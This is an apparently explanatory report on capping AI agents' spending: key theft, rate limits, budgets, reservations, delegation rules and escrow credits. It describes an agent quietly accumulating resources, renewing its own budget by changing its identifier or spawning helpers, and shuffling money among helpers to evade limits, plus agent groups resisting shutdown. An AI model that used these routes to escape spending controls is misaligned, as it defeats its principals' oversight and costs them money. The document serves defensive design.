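In February 2026, someone stole a Google Cloud key from a three-person software company in Mexico and used it to generate text and images with Gemini. The company usually spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the bill reached $82,314.44 in 48 hours, or about $1,700 an hour. The story comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers, who feared bankruptcy. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* adds that even a third of the bill could have ruined them. Google's representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their keys.

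A holding limit would not have helped, because Google billed the company afterwards instead of drawing on a prepaid balance. A daily dollar limit would have greatly reduced the bill. The company normally spent about $6 a day. If Google had enforced a cap of five times that, $30 per calendar day, the thief could have run up at most $90, because 48 hours span at most three calendar days.

Tom's Hardware found that the tools available at the time instead let developers set quotas on requests per day or per minute, and let Google Cloud customers set budget alerts. An alert sends a message when spending passes a threshold, but spending continues until somebody reads the message and acts.

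Thieves can spend faster than that. In zanbezi's *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, another forum user describes losing more than €4,000 an hour through an exposed key. According to a reply on the forum, Google has since introduced caps on billing accounts for Gemini. This kind of theft is called LLMjacking, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that such attacks have produced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day.

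A rate limit works well against these thefts because the thief tries to spend as much as he can before the owner cancels the key. The right rate depends partly on how long the owner takes to notice the theft.

### Honest work that comes in bursts

The Mexican company's thief spent hundreds of times its normal amount, so even a generous cap would have stopped him. But agents doing legitimate work also have busy days, and a tight cap would interrupt them too. *ACEM* (2026), which develops a method for estimating what agents' software work costs, cites Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. Typical use costs about $13 per developer per active day, and the large majority of users stay below $30 on any given day. A cap of $13 would therefore interrupt a lot of ordinary work, while a cap of $30 would interrupt much less and still stop a thief almost immediately.

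Interruptions can also waste money, because an agent that loses access halfway through a job may have to start again and pay for the first half twice. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem. They started eleven Claude Code agents at once through a single key, and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all eleven would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

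They then simulated a service that allowed 50 requests a minute. Five agents all finished their work, but when ten started together, all failed. HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the service, cut the failure rate among ten agents to 10% by spacing out requests and retrying refused ones. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, so the result is stronger evidence about fragile agents than about rate limits in general. Retrying mattered most. In a simulation of the original eleven agents, limiting simultaneous requests without retrying refused ones still left about 82% of the agents failing.

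A rate limit does less harm to legitimate work if the agent can wait. When Anthropic refuses a request for exceeding a per-minute limit, the response usually includes the number of seconds to wait before trying again. When a customer has reached its monthly cap, retrying fails until the month ends or Anthropic raises the cap. The agent needs to know which kind of refusal it has received, and it should save its work before it stops.

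A spending-rate limit can block urgent work. If the agent in the worked example has to rent $600 worth of processors for one afternoon, a $200 daily limit makes the job impossible, even though $600 is well within its $3,000 budget. The principal can approve an exception or permit a larger burst, but a thief could use the larger burst too.

### What a patient agent can spend

Over a long period T, the bound b + rT depends almost entirely on the rate r, and it keeps growing as T grows. With only its daily limit, the agent can spend $6,000 in 30 days, twice its cumulative budget, and $73,000 in a year. If the limit is reduced to $20 a day, the agent can still spend $73,000, but it takes ten years.

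An agent could therefore accumulate resources for itself without breaking the limit. It might spend $200 every day on prepaid computing credit and keep the credit. Because its spending would be the same each day, an alarm for sudden increases would never go off. A thief who knows the limit can also take a little each day if the owner doesn't check what the payments are for.

The same goes for mistakes. With a limit of $200 per calendar day, the eleven-day loop that Ye and Tan describe would have cost at most $2,400 instead of $47,000. But the loop ended because of the invoice, and a smaller invoice might not have alarmed anyone. If it had kept running at $200 a day, the loop would have reached $47,000 after 235 days.

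## Cumulative budgets: caps on total spending

A cumulative budget stops slow, steady spending, which holding limits and spending-rate limits both let through. If the agent in the worked example spends $200 every day, it uses up its $3,000 budget in 15 days, and its first payment on day 16 fails. The payment fails whether the agent is working, stuck in a loop or buying things for itself, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

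To enforce the budget, the software keeps a running total of what the agent has spent and checks it before each payment. The total never falls, even after a refund. Keeping it up to date can be difficult because the cost of a request is often available too late. Products also differ in which payments they add together.

### Overshoot

When a payment has a fixed price, the software can add the price to the total and refuse the payment if the result would exceed $3,000. A call to a language model has no fixed price. Ye and Tan point out that a budget therefore can't prevent a single expensive call from going over the limit. It can only stop the calls that follow. In one of their experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitoring software halted it.

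Docker's *Budget* documents spending caps in the company's software for running AI agents. The software checks the limit between turns, so a run can exceed it by the cost of the turn in progress. A sample message shows $0.0312 spent against a limit of $0.0300. Docker advises users to set the limit somewhat below the most they can spend.

Simultaneous requests make the overshoot larger, as with the Cloudflare limits described earlier. Suppose the total is $2,999 and the agent sends 200 requests at once, each costing $0.50. All of them pass, and the total reaches $3,099. In general, if the software checks only that the total is below B, and up to n requests costing at most m each can be in progress at once, spending stays below B + nm. To be sure of staying within $3,000 here, the principal would have to set the limit at $2,900.

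The recorded costs can also be wrong. Cloudflare's are estimates, so the company refers customers to the model provider for the exact bill. Docker's software records no cost for a model whose price it doesn't have, such as one on a private server. It displays a warning, but an agent that uses only such models will never reach a dollar limit unless the user enters a price.

### Reserve, execute, settle

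Software can avoid overshooting a budget by reserving the most that each request could cost before making it. Afterward, it records the actual cost and releases the unused money.

```
reserve:  if spent + reserved + maximum > 3000:  refuse
          otherwise:  reserved = reserved + maximum
execute:  make the call or payment
settle:   reserved = reserved − maximum
          spent = spent + actual cost
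```

The software has to check the budget and reserve the money in one step, so that no other request can be handled in between. Spent and reserved money together can then never exceed $3,000, because the software refuses any reservation that would take the total above that amount, and settling replaces the reserved maximum with an actual cost that is no larger.

Suppose the agent has $60 left and wants to make two model calls at once, each costing at most $40:

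| Step | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $2,940 | $0 | $60 |
| Call A reserves $40 | $2,940 | $40 | $20 |
| Call B asks for $40 and has to wait | $2,940 | $40 | $20 |
| Call A ends and cost $12 | $2,952 | $0 | $48 |
| Call B reserves $40 | $2,952 | $40 | $8 |
| Call B ends and cost $35 | $2,987 | $0 | $13 |

Call B waited unnecessarily, because the two calls together cost only $47. The method causes more of this unnecessary waiting when the maximum cost of a call is far above its usual cost. For example, fifty calls that might cost $2 each but usually cost ten cents tie up $100 to spend $5.

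The method requires a true maximum cost. For a model call, the software can count the input tokens in advance and cap the tokens the model may write, including reasoning tokens. If a model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a call with 20,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens costs no more than $0.12. Ye and Tan recommend capping output this way but still class dollar ceilings as only approximately enforceable. They would like model providers to offer reservations with a guaranteed hard limit. Slurm, which schedules jobs on shared computing clusters, makes a comparable reservation for running jobs.

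*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an option called "upto" in x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services. The buyer signs a maximum, and a named payment service later collects the actual amount. Until then, the buyer's software has to count the whole maximum as spent, because a dishonest service could take all of it. The researchers generated 30 such payments with a maximum above the approved price, and in every case their test programs could take more than the buyer had approved.

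If a payment times out, the agent may not know whether it went through. Releasing the reservation and signing a second payment can then mean paying twice. The same test included 30 such pairs of signed payments, and both payments in each pair could go through even though each looked correct by itself. The software should keep the reservation until the first payment has settled or expired.

### Whose total is it?

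Every running total covers a unit such as a session or a task, and the agent gets a new budget when the next one begins, so the choice of unit affects how much it can spend over time. If the agent in the worked example had a budget of $3,000 per session and started a new session every morning, it could spend $90,000 in 30 days.

Docker's budget works this way, covering a whole session however many messages the user sends. Each new session gets a new budget. Docker also keeps the totals only in working memory, so they return to zero if the server restarts, even when the agent resumes its old conversation. A script that automatically restarts failed jobs could therefore renew the budget every time the agent exhausts it. Lobstar Wilde's unplanned new session would also have renewed such a budget.

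Ye and Tan attach the budget to a task. Their Agent Contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I describes what the agent receives, and O describes what it must deliver. S lists the skills and tools it may use, R sets a budget for each resource, and T sets the start time and permitted duration. Φ contains the weighted success criteria, and Ψ contains the conditions that end the contract. In the worked example, R would include the $3,000 and T would include the 30 days.

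A contract ends in one of four ways. The agent fulfils it if the weights of the criteria it has met add up to a set threshold. It violates the contract if its use of any one resource reaches the budget, even if it has used little of the others. The contract can also expire or be cancelled. Ye and Tan suggest calculating the share used of each budget and of the permitted time, and tracking the largest. If an agent has $3,000 to spend over 30 days and spends $200 a day, then after 12 days it has used 40% of its time and 80% of its money. A warning set at 80% would reach the principal three days before the money ran out.

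The main options differ in what it takes to get a fresh budget:

| The budget belongs to | A fresh $3,000 becomes available when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A session | A new session starts | Daily restarts allow $90,000 in 30 days |
| A task | Someone opens a new task | Splitting one job into three allows $9,000 |
| A credential, such as a payment key | Someone issues a new key | Replacing a stolen key also renews the budget |
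| An agent | Someone creates another agent | Ten agents can spend $30,000 |
| The principal | The principal raises the limit | One wasteful agent can use up the money for all the others |

An agent should not be able to renew its own budget. Cloudflare can keep a separate total for each agent by reading an identifier that the customer's software attaches to every request. If the agent can change that identifier, it can get a new allowance. For people who log in through Cloudflare's access service, Cloudflare attaches the user's authenticated ID itself, which prevents this.

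A limit can also cover too few payments. Cloudflare lets a customer cap spending on one model and switch to a cheaper one when the agent reaches the cap. The agent keeps working, but its total spending is unlimited unless another rule covers the cheaper model. A principal can guard against both problems by combining a narrow budget with a broad one. Docker applies all the budgets that cover an agent and stops the run when any of them runs out.

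### Gross and net counting

So far, the running total has counted gross spending, meaning everything the agent pays out. A net budget subtracts what the agent earns. If the agent in the worked example earns $150 a day while spending $200, its net spending is $50 a day. A net budget of $3,000 then lasts 60 days instead of 15, and the agent can spend $12,000 in that time.

If the agent spends s a day and earns e, a net budget of B lasts B / (s − e) days and permits total spending of Bs / (s − e). The table shows how quickly this total grows for an agent that spends $200 a day and has no other limit or end date.

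| Earnings per day | Days until the net budget runs out | Total spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 15 | $3,000 |
| $100 | 30 | $6,000 |
| $150 | 60 | $12,000 |
| $190 | 300 | $60,000 |
| $200 or more | Never | No limit |

A net budget caps how much the principal can lose, provided the earnings are real, but a profitable agent can still buy processors indefinitely. A principal who is mainly worried about the bill may reasonably prefer a net budget, while one who is worried about an agent gathering resources for itself should cap gross spending. A net budget also requires deciding which kinds of receipts count as earnings. If loans count, an agent can extend its budget by borrowing.

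Gross counting suits some work badly. An agent that exchanges $10,000 of one currency for $9,970 of another has paid out $10,000 and lost only $30. A gross budget of $3,000 would block the trade. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, proposes a more careful net measure for agents that trade cryptocurrency. A guard simulates each proposed transaction and calculates the loss it can't explain:

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

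Δₐ is the change in the wallet's holdings of asset a, pₐ is the asset's price, and πₐ is the amount sent to payees on an approved list. If the agent makes the trade above and pays an approved supplier $2,000 in the same transaction, the wallet loses $2,030. The guard subtracts the $2,000 and charges $30 to a loss budget of $5,000 per session. Separate caps limit how much each approved payee can receive. The guard also refuses any transaction that loses more than 3% of the value traded plus $25.

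Prices may move between the simulation and the transaction, so the guard sets a minimum result for each transaction, and the wallet cancels it if the outcome is worse. Before signing, the guard checks that the worst permitted outcome would fit within the budget, much as a reservation does.

Ghosh tested the loss budget against a slow drain, in which a misled agent makes 20 to 30 trades through a dishonest exchange. Each trade loses about 1.8%, too little to break the 3% rule. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. With the guard, the attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in nine of the ten variants, and the guard blocked the first trade in the tenth. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, but the cap follows from the arithmetic, so these results mainly confirm that the software applied it correctly. The cap applies only within a session, so an attacker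 who could repeat the attack over ten sessions could take almost $50,000.

Honest trading uses up the loss budget too, because fees and unfavourable price movements count as losses. The budget ran short in three of five simulated sessions of 40 honest transactions each, blocking nine transactions. Ghosh suggests letting the budget grow with the volume of trading. That would help honest agents, but an attacker could then enlarge the budget by persuading an agent to trade more.

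The credits in a net measure also need checking. Ghosh's first draft subtracted the amount the agent intended to pay an approved payee. An attacker could exploit this with a token that charges a fee on every transfer, because the fee went to the attacker while the guard counted it as part of the payment. An independent audit found the flaw, and the guard now credits only what the payee receives.

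### Telling the model its budget

Software can also tell the model how much of its budget remains, in the hope that it will plan accordingly. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement, as opposed to hard enforcement, in which a monitor halts the agent. They tested the two together on 70 programming problems, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes.

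The agents tried each problem with and without a contract. Under the contract, they could use up to 50,000 tokens, three rounds of revision and six model calls, and they were told how many tokens and rounds they had used. Without it, they had no token limit, could take up to six rounds and were not told their usage.

| Result | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
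| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 (60.0%) | 37 of 70 (52.9%) |

The contract cut token use by 90%. Ye and Tan found no statistically significant difference in success (p = 0.13; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time). But 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss, and solving five fewer would matter to most users.

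The 50,000-token cutoff can't have caused the saving, because no run under the contract reached it. Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million for those runs, and a single run of 50,000 tokens would have raised it to at least 30 million. The saving must have come from the tighter limits on rounds and calls, the information in the prompts, or both. Calls fell by half, and the average tokens per call fell from about 3,800 to about 770. The agents may have written less because they knew their budget, or they may have had less to reread, since each extra round lengthens the conversation.

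The agents in the experiment used only 7% of their budgets on average, so it provides little evidence about whether models obey a stated budget. The agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 is more informative, because its prompt had also stated the budget.

Ye and Tan cite earlier studies with similar findings. TALE (2024), which puts a token budget in the prompt, found that models often exceed tight budgets, but it still reduced token use by 68% with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. BudgetThinker (2025) controlled token use much more precisely by training the model to respond to reminders inserted as it wrote. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that giving agents a larger budget for tool calls didn't improve their results by itself, but making them aware of the budget helped them use the extra calls.

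Telling a model its budget can save a lot of money on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within that budget. Newer models may do so more reliably, but the principal still needs a hard limit for when they don't.

A tight budget can also make the work worse. Ye and Tan gave an agent 50 logic puzzles. With 90 seconds and medium reasoning effort, it solved 86%. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70%, and 26% of its attempts ran out of time.

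### The $47,000 loop

The eleven-day loop that Ye and Tan describe is the standard example of what a budget would prevent, though its details are uncertain. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium post that the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025, and Ye and Tan cite the Tech Startups version. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company that was building a product to prevent such failures, and cautions that the account is partly promotional.

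The reported costs are also inconsistent. Anhaia and ZenML both list weekly bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658, and neither explains the remaining $21,342 of the $47,000. If the whole $47,000 was spent within the eleven days, the loop cost about $178 an hour. But ZenML spreads the sum over four weeks, and the $18,400 bill for the last week works out to about $110 an hour.

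A $3,000 budget would have stopped the loop after about 17 hours at the higher rate and 27 hours at the lower one. Anhaia argues that a cap of $50 per conversation would have stopped it in the first week. A per-conversation cap works well against loops because an agent stuck in one conversation never starts another. Anhaia also recommends checking for repeated requests, which could catch a loop on its second turn, long before it had spent $50.

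Budgets also limit the damage from ordinary waste. ZenML describes agents that loaded entire sets of documentation for every request. Each request used 45,000 tokens instead of the expected 1,000, and the daily cost was $1,350 instead of $30. A $3,000 budget would last 100 days at the expected rate but only a little over two days at the actual rate, so the principal would soon find out that something was wrong.

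### The whole sum at once

A cumulative budget does not limit how fast an agent spends. With no other limit, the agent in the worked example can spend its entire $3,000 in the first minute, and so can a thief. The amount at risk is the unspent budget, B − S(t), which shrinks as the agent spends. After ten days of spending at $200 a day, a thief can take at most $1,000.

A thief or a bad purchase may use up the budget on the first day. The principal then loses that money and also has to abandon the unfinished task or pay again to complete it.

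A budget also doesn't limit how much the agent holds. An agent that earns $150 a day and spends nothing holds $4,500 more after 30 days and hasn't used any of its budget.

### How much a daily allowance authorises

A principal who wants a total cap may find that his wallet offers only a daily allowance. The two are easy to confuse on a screen that says "$200 per day". You and colleagues calculate the total that such a permission authorises. If the allowance is p per period and the permission is valid during n periods, anyone who controls it can spend

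A = p × n

With a limit of $200 a day, a seven-day permission allows $1,400 in total spending and a 30-day permission allows $6,000. If the 30 days start at noon and the allowance resets at midnight, the permission spans 31 calendar days and allows $6,200. Without an expiry date, total spending has no limit.

This calculation is part of a broader test of what You and colleagues call authority closure. When an agent pays in cryptocurrency, its wallet signs a digital object, such as a payment or a permission to spend. The object's authority closure is the set of all sequences of transfers that someone holding it could carry out. The object is safe only if every sequence stays within the buyer's instructions on payee, currency, total and time.

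The researchers generated 2,130 signed objects, some matching the buyer's instructions and others containing mistakes or manipulations. They then ran 62,979 programs, many of which tried to move money in ways the buyer had not approved. The programs found violations in 1,680 objects. Closure, the researchers' checking software, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450.

Simpler checks did much worse. Simulating the intended payment missed 840 of the 1,680 bad objects. The missed objects included 30 periodic permissions whose total exceeded the buyer's cap. Simulating one payment doesn't show how many more will follow. When the researchers altered Closure to treat a periodic allowance as a total, it wrongly accepted 25 objects.

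You et al. created both the objects and the checker, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. An automated tool that composed its own attacks provides some independent support. It found violations in 49 of the 56 bad objects it tried and in none of the good ones. The test didn't measure how often real wallets sign permissions like these.

To enforce the $3,000 budget through such a wallet, the principal can add a total cap to the daily allowance or let the permission expire after 15 daily periods. He should also check whether the expiry date applies to spending or only to submitting the permission. The deadline on an EIP-2612 permit, a common type of permission, applies only to submission. Once someone has submitted the permit, the right to spend never expires. In one test, the buyer approved a payment of $285.09, to be made within about two days. A program submitted the permit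 immediately, waited until 30 days after the buyer's time limit, and moved the full amount to an attacker's address.

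## Limits when agents delegate to other agents

So far, each limit has applied to one agent, but an agent with a large job may create helpers and give each of them part of the work. If the agent in the worked example creates ten helpers, each with the same limits as its own, the group of eleven can hold and spend eleven times as much as one agent. If every helper then creates ten more, the group grows to 111 agents.

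| Most the group can do | One agent | With ten helpers | With ten helpers and their hundred helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at one time | $500 | $5,500 | $55,500 |
| Spend per calendar day | $200 | $2,200 | $22,200 |
| Spend in ten minutes around midnight | $400 | $4,400 | $44,400 |
| Spend in total | $3,000 | $33,000 | $333,000 |

These amounts assume that the account behind the wallets has enough money. A shared limit stops this growth by capping the group's combined holdings or spending. Under a shared budget of $3,000, 111 agents together can spend no more than one agent could.

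### Ways around a limit per agent

Agents can get around a holding limit by moving money among themselves. Suppose an agent with $500 in its wallet can't accept a customer's $200 payment without exceeding its limit. If it first sends $200 to a helper with an empty wallet, it can accept the payment, and the two agents together hold $700. A wallet provider that checks each wallet separately won't detect this.

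A per-agent spending-rate limit fails to limit combined spending when agents spend at the same time. Even with sliding windows, eleven agents can spend $2,200 in one minute while each stays within its $200 limit. This can happen without planning. If the daily limit resets at midnight, every helper that has used up its allowance has to wait until then, so they all resume spending at once.

A cumulative budget doesn't limit total spending if each new agent starts with a fresh one. An agent can create a helper, let it spend its $3,000, shut it down and create another. Suppose the principal allows only one helper at a time and takes back any money left when it shuts down. The agent and its current helper can then hold at most $1,000 between them, but the agent and its successive helpers can still spend any amount in total. They can also spend any amount in a day, because a helper created at noon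 starts with an unused $200 daily limit. To control spending by limiting the number of helpers, the principal has to cap how many the agent ever creates.

### The conservation rule

A better solution is to take the helpers' budgets out of the agent's own. Under this conservation rule, an agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its helpers may not exceed its budget, so creating more agents doesn't increase the total they can spend. An agent with $3,000 might keep $1,200 and give $1,000 to a research helper and $800 to a coding helper. The research helper might then give $400 of its $1,000 to a helper of its own.

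Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove that the rule keeps total spending within the original budget, however many levels of helpers there are. Let B(A) be agent A's budget and c(A) the amount it spends itself. The rule for every agent A is

c(A) + Σ B(h) ≤ B(A)

where the sum covers the helpers h that A created directly. Let T(A) be the combined spending of A and all the agents below it:

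T(A) = c(A) + Σ T(h)

The claim is that T(A) ≤ B(A) for every agent, and the proof is by induction from the bottom of the tree. An agent without helpers spends only for itself, so T(A) = c(A), which the rule keeps within B(A). Now take an agent whose helpers all satisfy the claim, so that T(h) ≤ B(h) for each of them. Then

T(A) = c(A) + Σ T(h) ≤ c(A) + Σ B(h) ≤ B(A)

and the agent satisfies the claim too. Repeating this step level by level reaches the root, the agent that received its budget from the principal. Its T(A) is the spending of the whole group.

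A rule that limits how much an agent can delegate also has to count the agent's own spending. Ye and Tan require an agent's subcontracts to add up to no more than its own budget, and separately require the whole system to stay within its total. With the subcontract rule alone, an agent with a $3,000 budget could hand out $3,000 and spend another $3,000 itself, and three levels of agents could spend $9,000. The agent's own use is easy to overlook. In a sample allocation by Talluri and colleagues, a coordinating agent with 30 rounds of work and 100 tool calls gives its three helpers exactly 30 rounds and 100 calls between them, so under the full rule it couldn't use any rounds itself.

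The software checks the whole plan before the first model call, in a single pass through the agents and the links between them. A plan that allocates too much therefore fails before it has cost anything. But nobody knows in advance what an agent will spend on its own work, so the plan has to set aside a fixed amount for each agent. If an agent creates another agent partway through the task, the software has to check the budget again.

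The theorem also assumes that every tool call uses a known, fixed amount of the budget. When the amount varies, as it does with language models, Talluri and colleagues guarantee only that average spending stays within the budget. They add a formula that gives an upper limit on the probability of large overruns. For an agent that takes up to 50 steps of at most 6,000 tokens each, with a budget of 100,000 tokens, the formula puts the chance of using twice the budget below about 1 in 67,000, but the chance of a 30% overrun only below 37%. Reserving the maximum each call could use before making it keeps every agent within its share.

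### An agent that exceeded its share

Ye and Tan tested their version of the rule on a chain of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. The coordinating software could allocate at most 100,000 tokens among them, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Across 50 topics in technology, science, business, health and society, the software never allocated more than the 100,000 tokens.

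However, one of these runs included the agent mentioned earlier that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. If the shares added up to the full 100,000 and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the group would have used 116,000 tokens without breaking the allocation rule.

The 50 clean allocations show that the software can add up shares correctly, but the proof also needs each agent to stay within its share, which is harder. Ye and Tan recommend keeping 10–15% of a group's budget in reserve for unexpected costs, but even a 15% reserve of 15,000 tokens would not have covered this overrun of 16,000.

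They also ran the topics without contracts and had language models grade the reports. The variance of the grades was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run reduces the factor to 1.4, so the experiment is weak evidence that budgets make a group's work more consistent.

### Dividing holding limits and spending-rate limits

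The theorem by Talluri and colleagues covers quantities that only rise, such as tokens used and tool calls made. It doesn't cover holdings, which can fall, or spending-rate allowances, which renew. An agent can still divide holding and spending-rate limits among helpers in much the same way, but the shares must meet extra conditions.

When an agent gives a helper part of its holding limit, its own limit has to fall by the same amount. If the agent in the worked example gives a helper a limit of $200, it keeps a limit of $300. If it holds $450, it must first send at least $150 to the helper or back to the principal. The two wallets can then never hold more than $500 together. Money in transit between the wallets has to count as well. Otherwise the helper could send its $200 to the agent by a slow transfer and receive a $200 top-up before the money arrived. The pair could then have $700 until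 the wallet provider swept out the excess.

A daily limit of $200 can be split into $100 for each of two helpers, provided both allowances renew at the same time. If the first renews at midnight and the second at noon, the second helper can spend $100 in the morning and another $100 in the afternoon, so the pair can spend $300 in one calendar day. Sliding 24-hour windows avoid this because they limit each helper to $100, and the pair to $200, over any 24 hours.

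With a token bucket, the agent has to divide both the maximum and the refill rate among its helpers. If ten helpers have buckets that each gain $20 a day, they will average no more than $200 a day in total in the long run. But if each bucket can hold $200, the helpers can spend $2,000 at once. Capping each bucket at $20 would limit that to $200.

Shares also need care when a helper shuts down. Suppose two helpers may spend $100 a day each, and one spends its $100 in the morning and closes. If the agent gives a replacement another $100 for the same day, the group can spend $300. How soon the agent can reuse a share depends on the type of limit:

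| Share of a | When the agent can give it to another helper |
|---|---|
| Holding limit | When the closed helper's wallet is empty and no money is on its way in or out |
| Spending-rate limit | The unspent part immediately, and the rest when the spending drops out of the period |
| Cumulative budget | The unspent part immediately, and the rest never |

### Shared pools and fixed shares

An agent with a $3,000 budget can give ten helpers $300 each or let them all draw on one pool. Fixed shares are simple, and a helper stuck in a loop can waste only $300. But a helper that needs $400 has to stop at $300, even if the other nine have barely spent anything. If the agent doesn't know how many helpers it will need, it also has to reserve money for helpers it may never create.

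A pool lets money go to whichever helpers need it, but one faulty helper can spend all of it before the others have finished. The helpers also have to take turns reserving money, because the software that keeps the running total has to handle reservations one at a time. If that software breaks down, all ten helpers must stop.

Ye and Tan combine the two. The agent sets a reserve aside and divides the rest equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each job, or according to what the helpers request. Requests need a cap, since helpers may ask for too much. For a proportional division, helper j receives

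b(j) = (w(j) / Σ w) × (B − reserve)

where w(j) is the estimated difficulty of its job. With $3,000, a 10% reserve and three jobs of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, the helpers receive $450, $900 and $1,350. If the first one finishes after spending $250, its remaining $200 joins the $300 reserve, and the others can draw on the $500.

A principal could also keep a single pool and cap each helper's total withdrawals. With a cap of $600 on a $3,000 pool, no helper can use more than a fifth of the money, though five faulty helpers could still empty the pool. Slurm's account trees allow a similar arrangement on computing clusters, with limits on both a group and its members.

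Helpers that lose contact with a shared pool can't all keep drawing on it without risking overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves this. Suppose a pool contains $50 when a network failure cuts two helpers off from it and from each other. If each helper must be able to keep working, it has to approve a $50 purchase when it is the only one that wants to buy. But it can't tell whether the other helper wants to buy too, and if both do, they spend $100. To prevent this, either the helpers must wait for the connection to return, or someone must have assigned the $50 to one of them beforehand.

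### Refunds after a timeout

Returning a helper's unused budget to the pool is safe only if the software has an accurate record of what the helper has spent. Zhu and Wang describe how a lost message can lead to overspending even when the allocations add up correctly. In a dollar version of their example, an agent has $400 left and gives $200 each to helpers A and B. B spends its $200. A sends a $200 payment, but the reply gets lost. After a while the software marks the payment as failed, takes back A's $200 and gives it to B, which spends it. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total spent to $600 against a budget of $400.

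Waiting longer doesn't solve this. However long the software waits, a payment that failed looks the same as one whose confirmation is late.

Zhu and Wang propose escrow credits, units of budget that only one agent can own at a time. Every unit is always in exactly one of six states, and the totals satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Credits in transit are moving between agents, and neither agent can spend them. Before a helper pays for something, the software reserves the most that the payment could cost. It then moves those credits into quarantine and signs a permit for that exact payment. The payment goes through a trusted service called a gateway, which accepts a new payment only with a valid permit and refuses to make the same payment twice. If the software reserved $200 and the gateway returns a receipt for $150, the software commits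 $150 and returns the other $50 to the helper.

With escrow credits, the same lost reply does no damage:

| Event | Available | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive $200 each | $400 | $0 | $0 |
| B makes a $200 payment | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| A sends a $200 payment and gets no reply | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| The software stops waiting | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| A's receipt arrives | $0 | $0 | $400 |

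If A's payment never went through, the credits can come back only when the gateway certifies that it didn't accept the payment and never will. Before certifying this, the gateway starts refusing all new requests made under the helper's old credits. Without the certificate, the $200 stays in quarantine or the principal writes it off as forfeited. The principal hasn't necessarily lost any money, since the credits are only permission to spend it, but the agents have $200 less to spend. A faulty helper can tie up its whole share this way, so Zhu and Wang recommend capping what each helper may reserve, limiting the number of levels of helpers and asking a person to review large or long-lasting quarantines.

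Escrow credits also work when an agent has more than one parent, a case the induction proof doesn't cover. For example, two helpers might pass their work to the same reviewer, along with their claims on the same $200. If the reviewer's software added the claims, it would count $400. Escrow credits carry a record of where they came from, and the software merges only credits that don't overlap.

The guarantee depends on nine assumptions, and the most demanding concern the gateway. It must enforce the maximum charge on every payment, keep reliable records and never issue contradictory certificates. All payments must also go through it, because an agent with its own credit card number could spend outside the system and the credits would still add up.

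Zhu and Wang checked every reachable state of a small model with two units of budget and two agents, and none of the 16,592 states broke the rules. When they changed the model to refund credits after a timeout, an unsafe refund appeared within a few steps. In a separate model of merging, four units of budget became eight when they weakened the checks on merged credits.

They also built a prototype and ran it through ten scenarios, killing one of its processes nine times in all. An independent checker found no overspending, and it caught the fault they introduced by adding refunds after a timeout. The prototype doesn't transfer credits between separate stores or merge them, so they tested those parts of delegation only in the small models. The prototype tests used no language models or real payment companies. They support the logic of the method, but a commercial payment service may not offer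 the certificates the method needs.

### Groups of agents with different principals

A shared budget works when one principal pays for the whole group, but no single budget covers agents that work together for different principals. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers this case. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first emerge from a network of specialised agents. It warns that such a group could gather enough computing power and other resources to outcompete everyone else and resist attempts to stop it.

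One proposal is for agents to trade with each other in a controlled market. Its operators would watch for an unusual concentration of resources in one group, and could respond by raising transaction fees or limiting how often agents can make requests. In a serious case, they could pause all non-essential activity. If a group began to monopolise computing power, or an agent created new agents too quickly, automated controls could isolate the agents involved and impose strict quotas.

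The proposal also includes a tax on "excessive or dangerous" accumulation of computing power or influence. The tax appears only in a summary table, without a rate or a definition of "excessive". It would make accumulation more expensive without capping it, so an agent that earned more from extra processors than it paid in tax could keep buying them.

All of these measures require a way to tell which agents belong together. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an identity that nobody can forge and tie it to a legal owner. The operators could then add up everything that belongs to one owner, so a company could no longer hide its holdings by creating a hundred helpers. Cooperating agents with different owners would be harder to detect. The researchers suggest looking for clusters in the record of who deals with whom, but ordinary business partners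 also deal with each other often.

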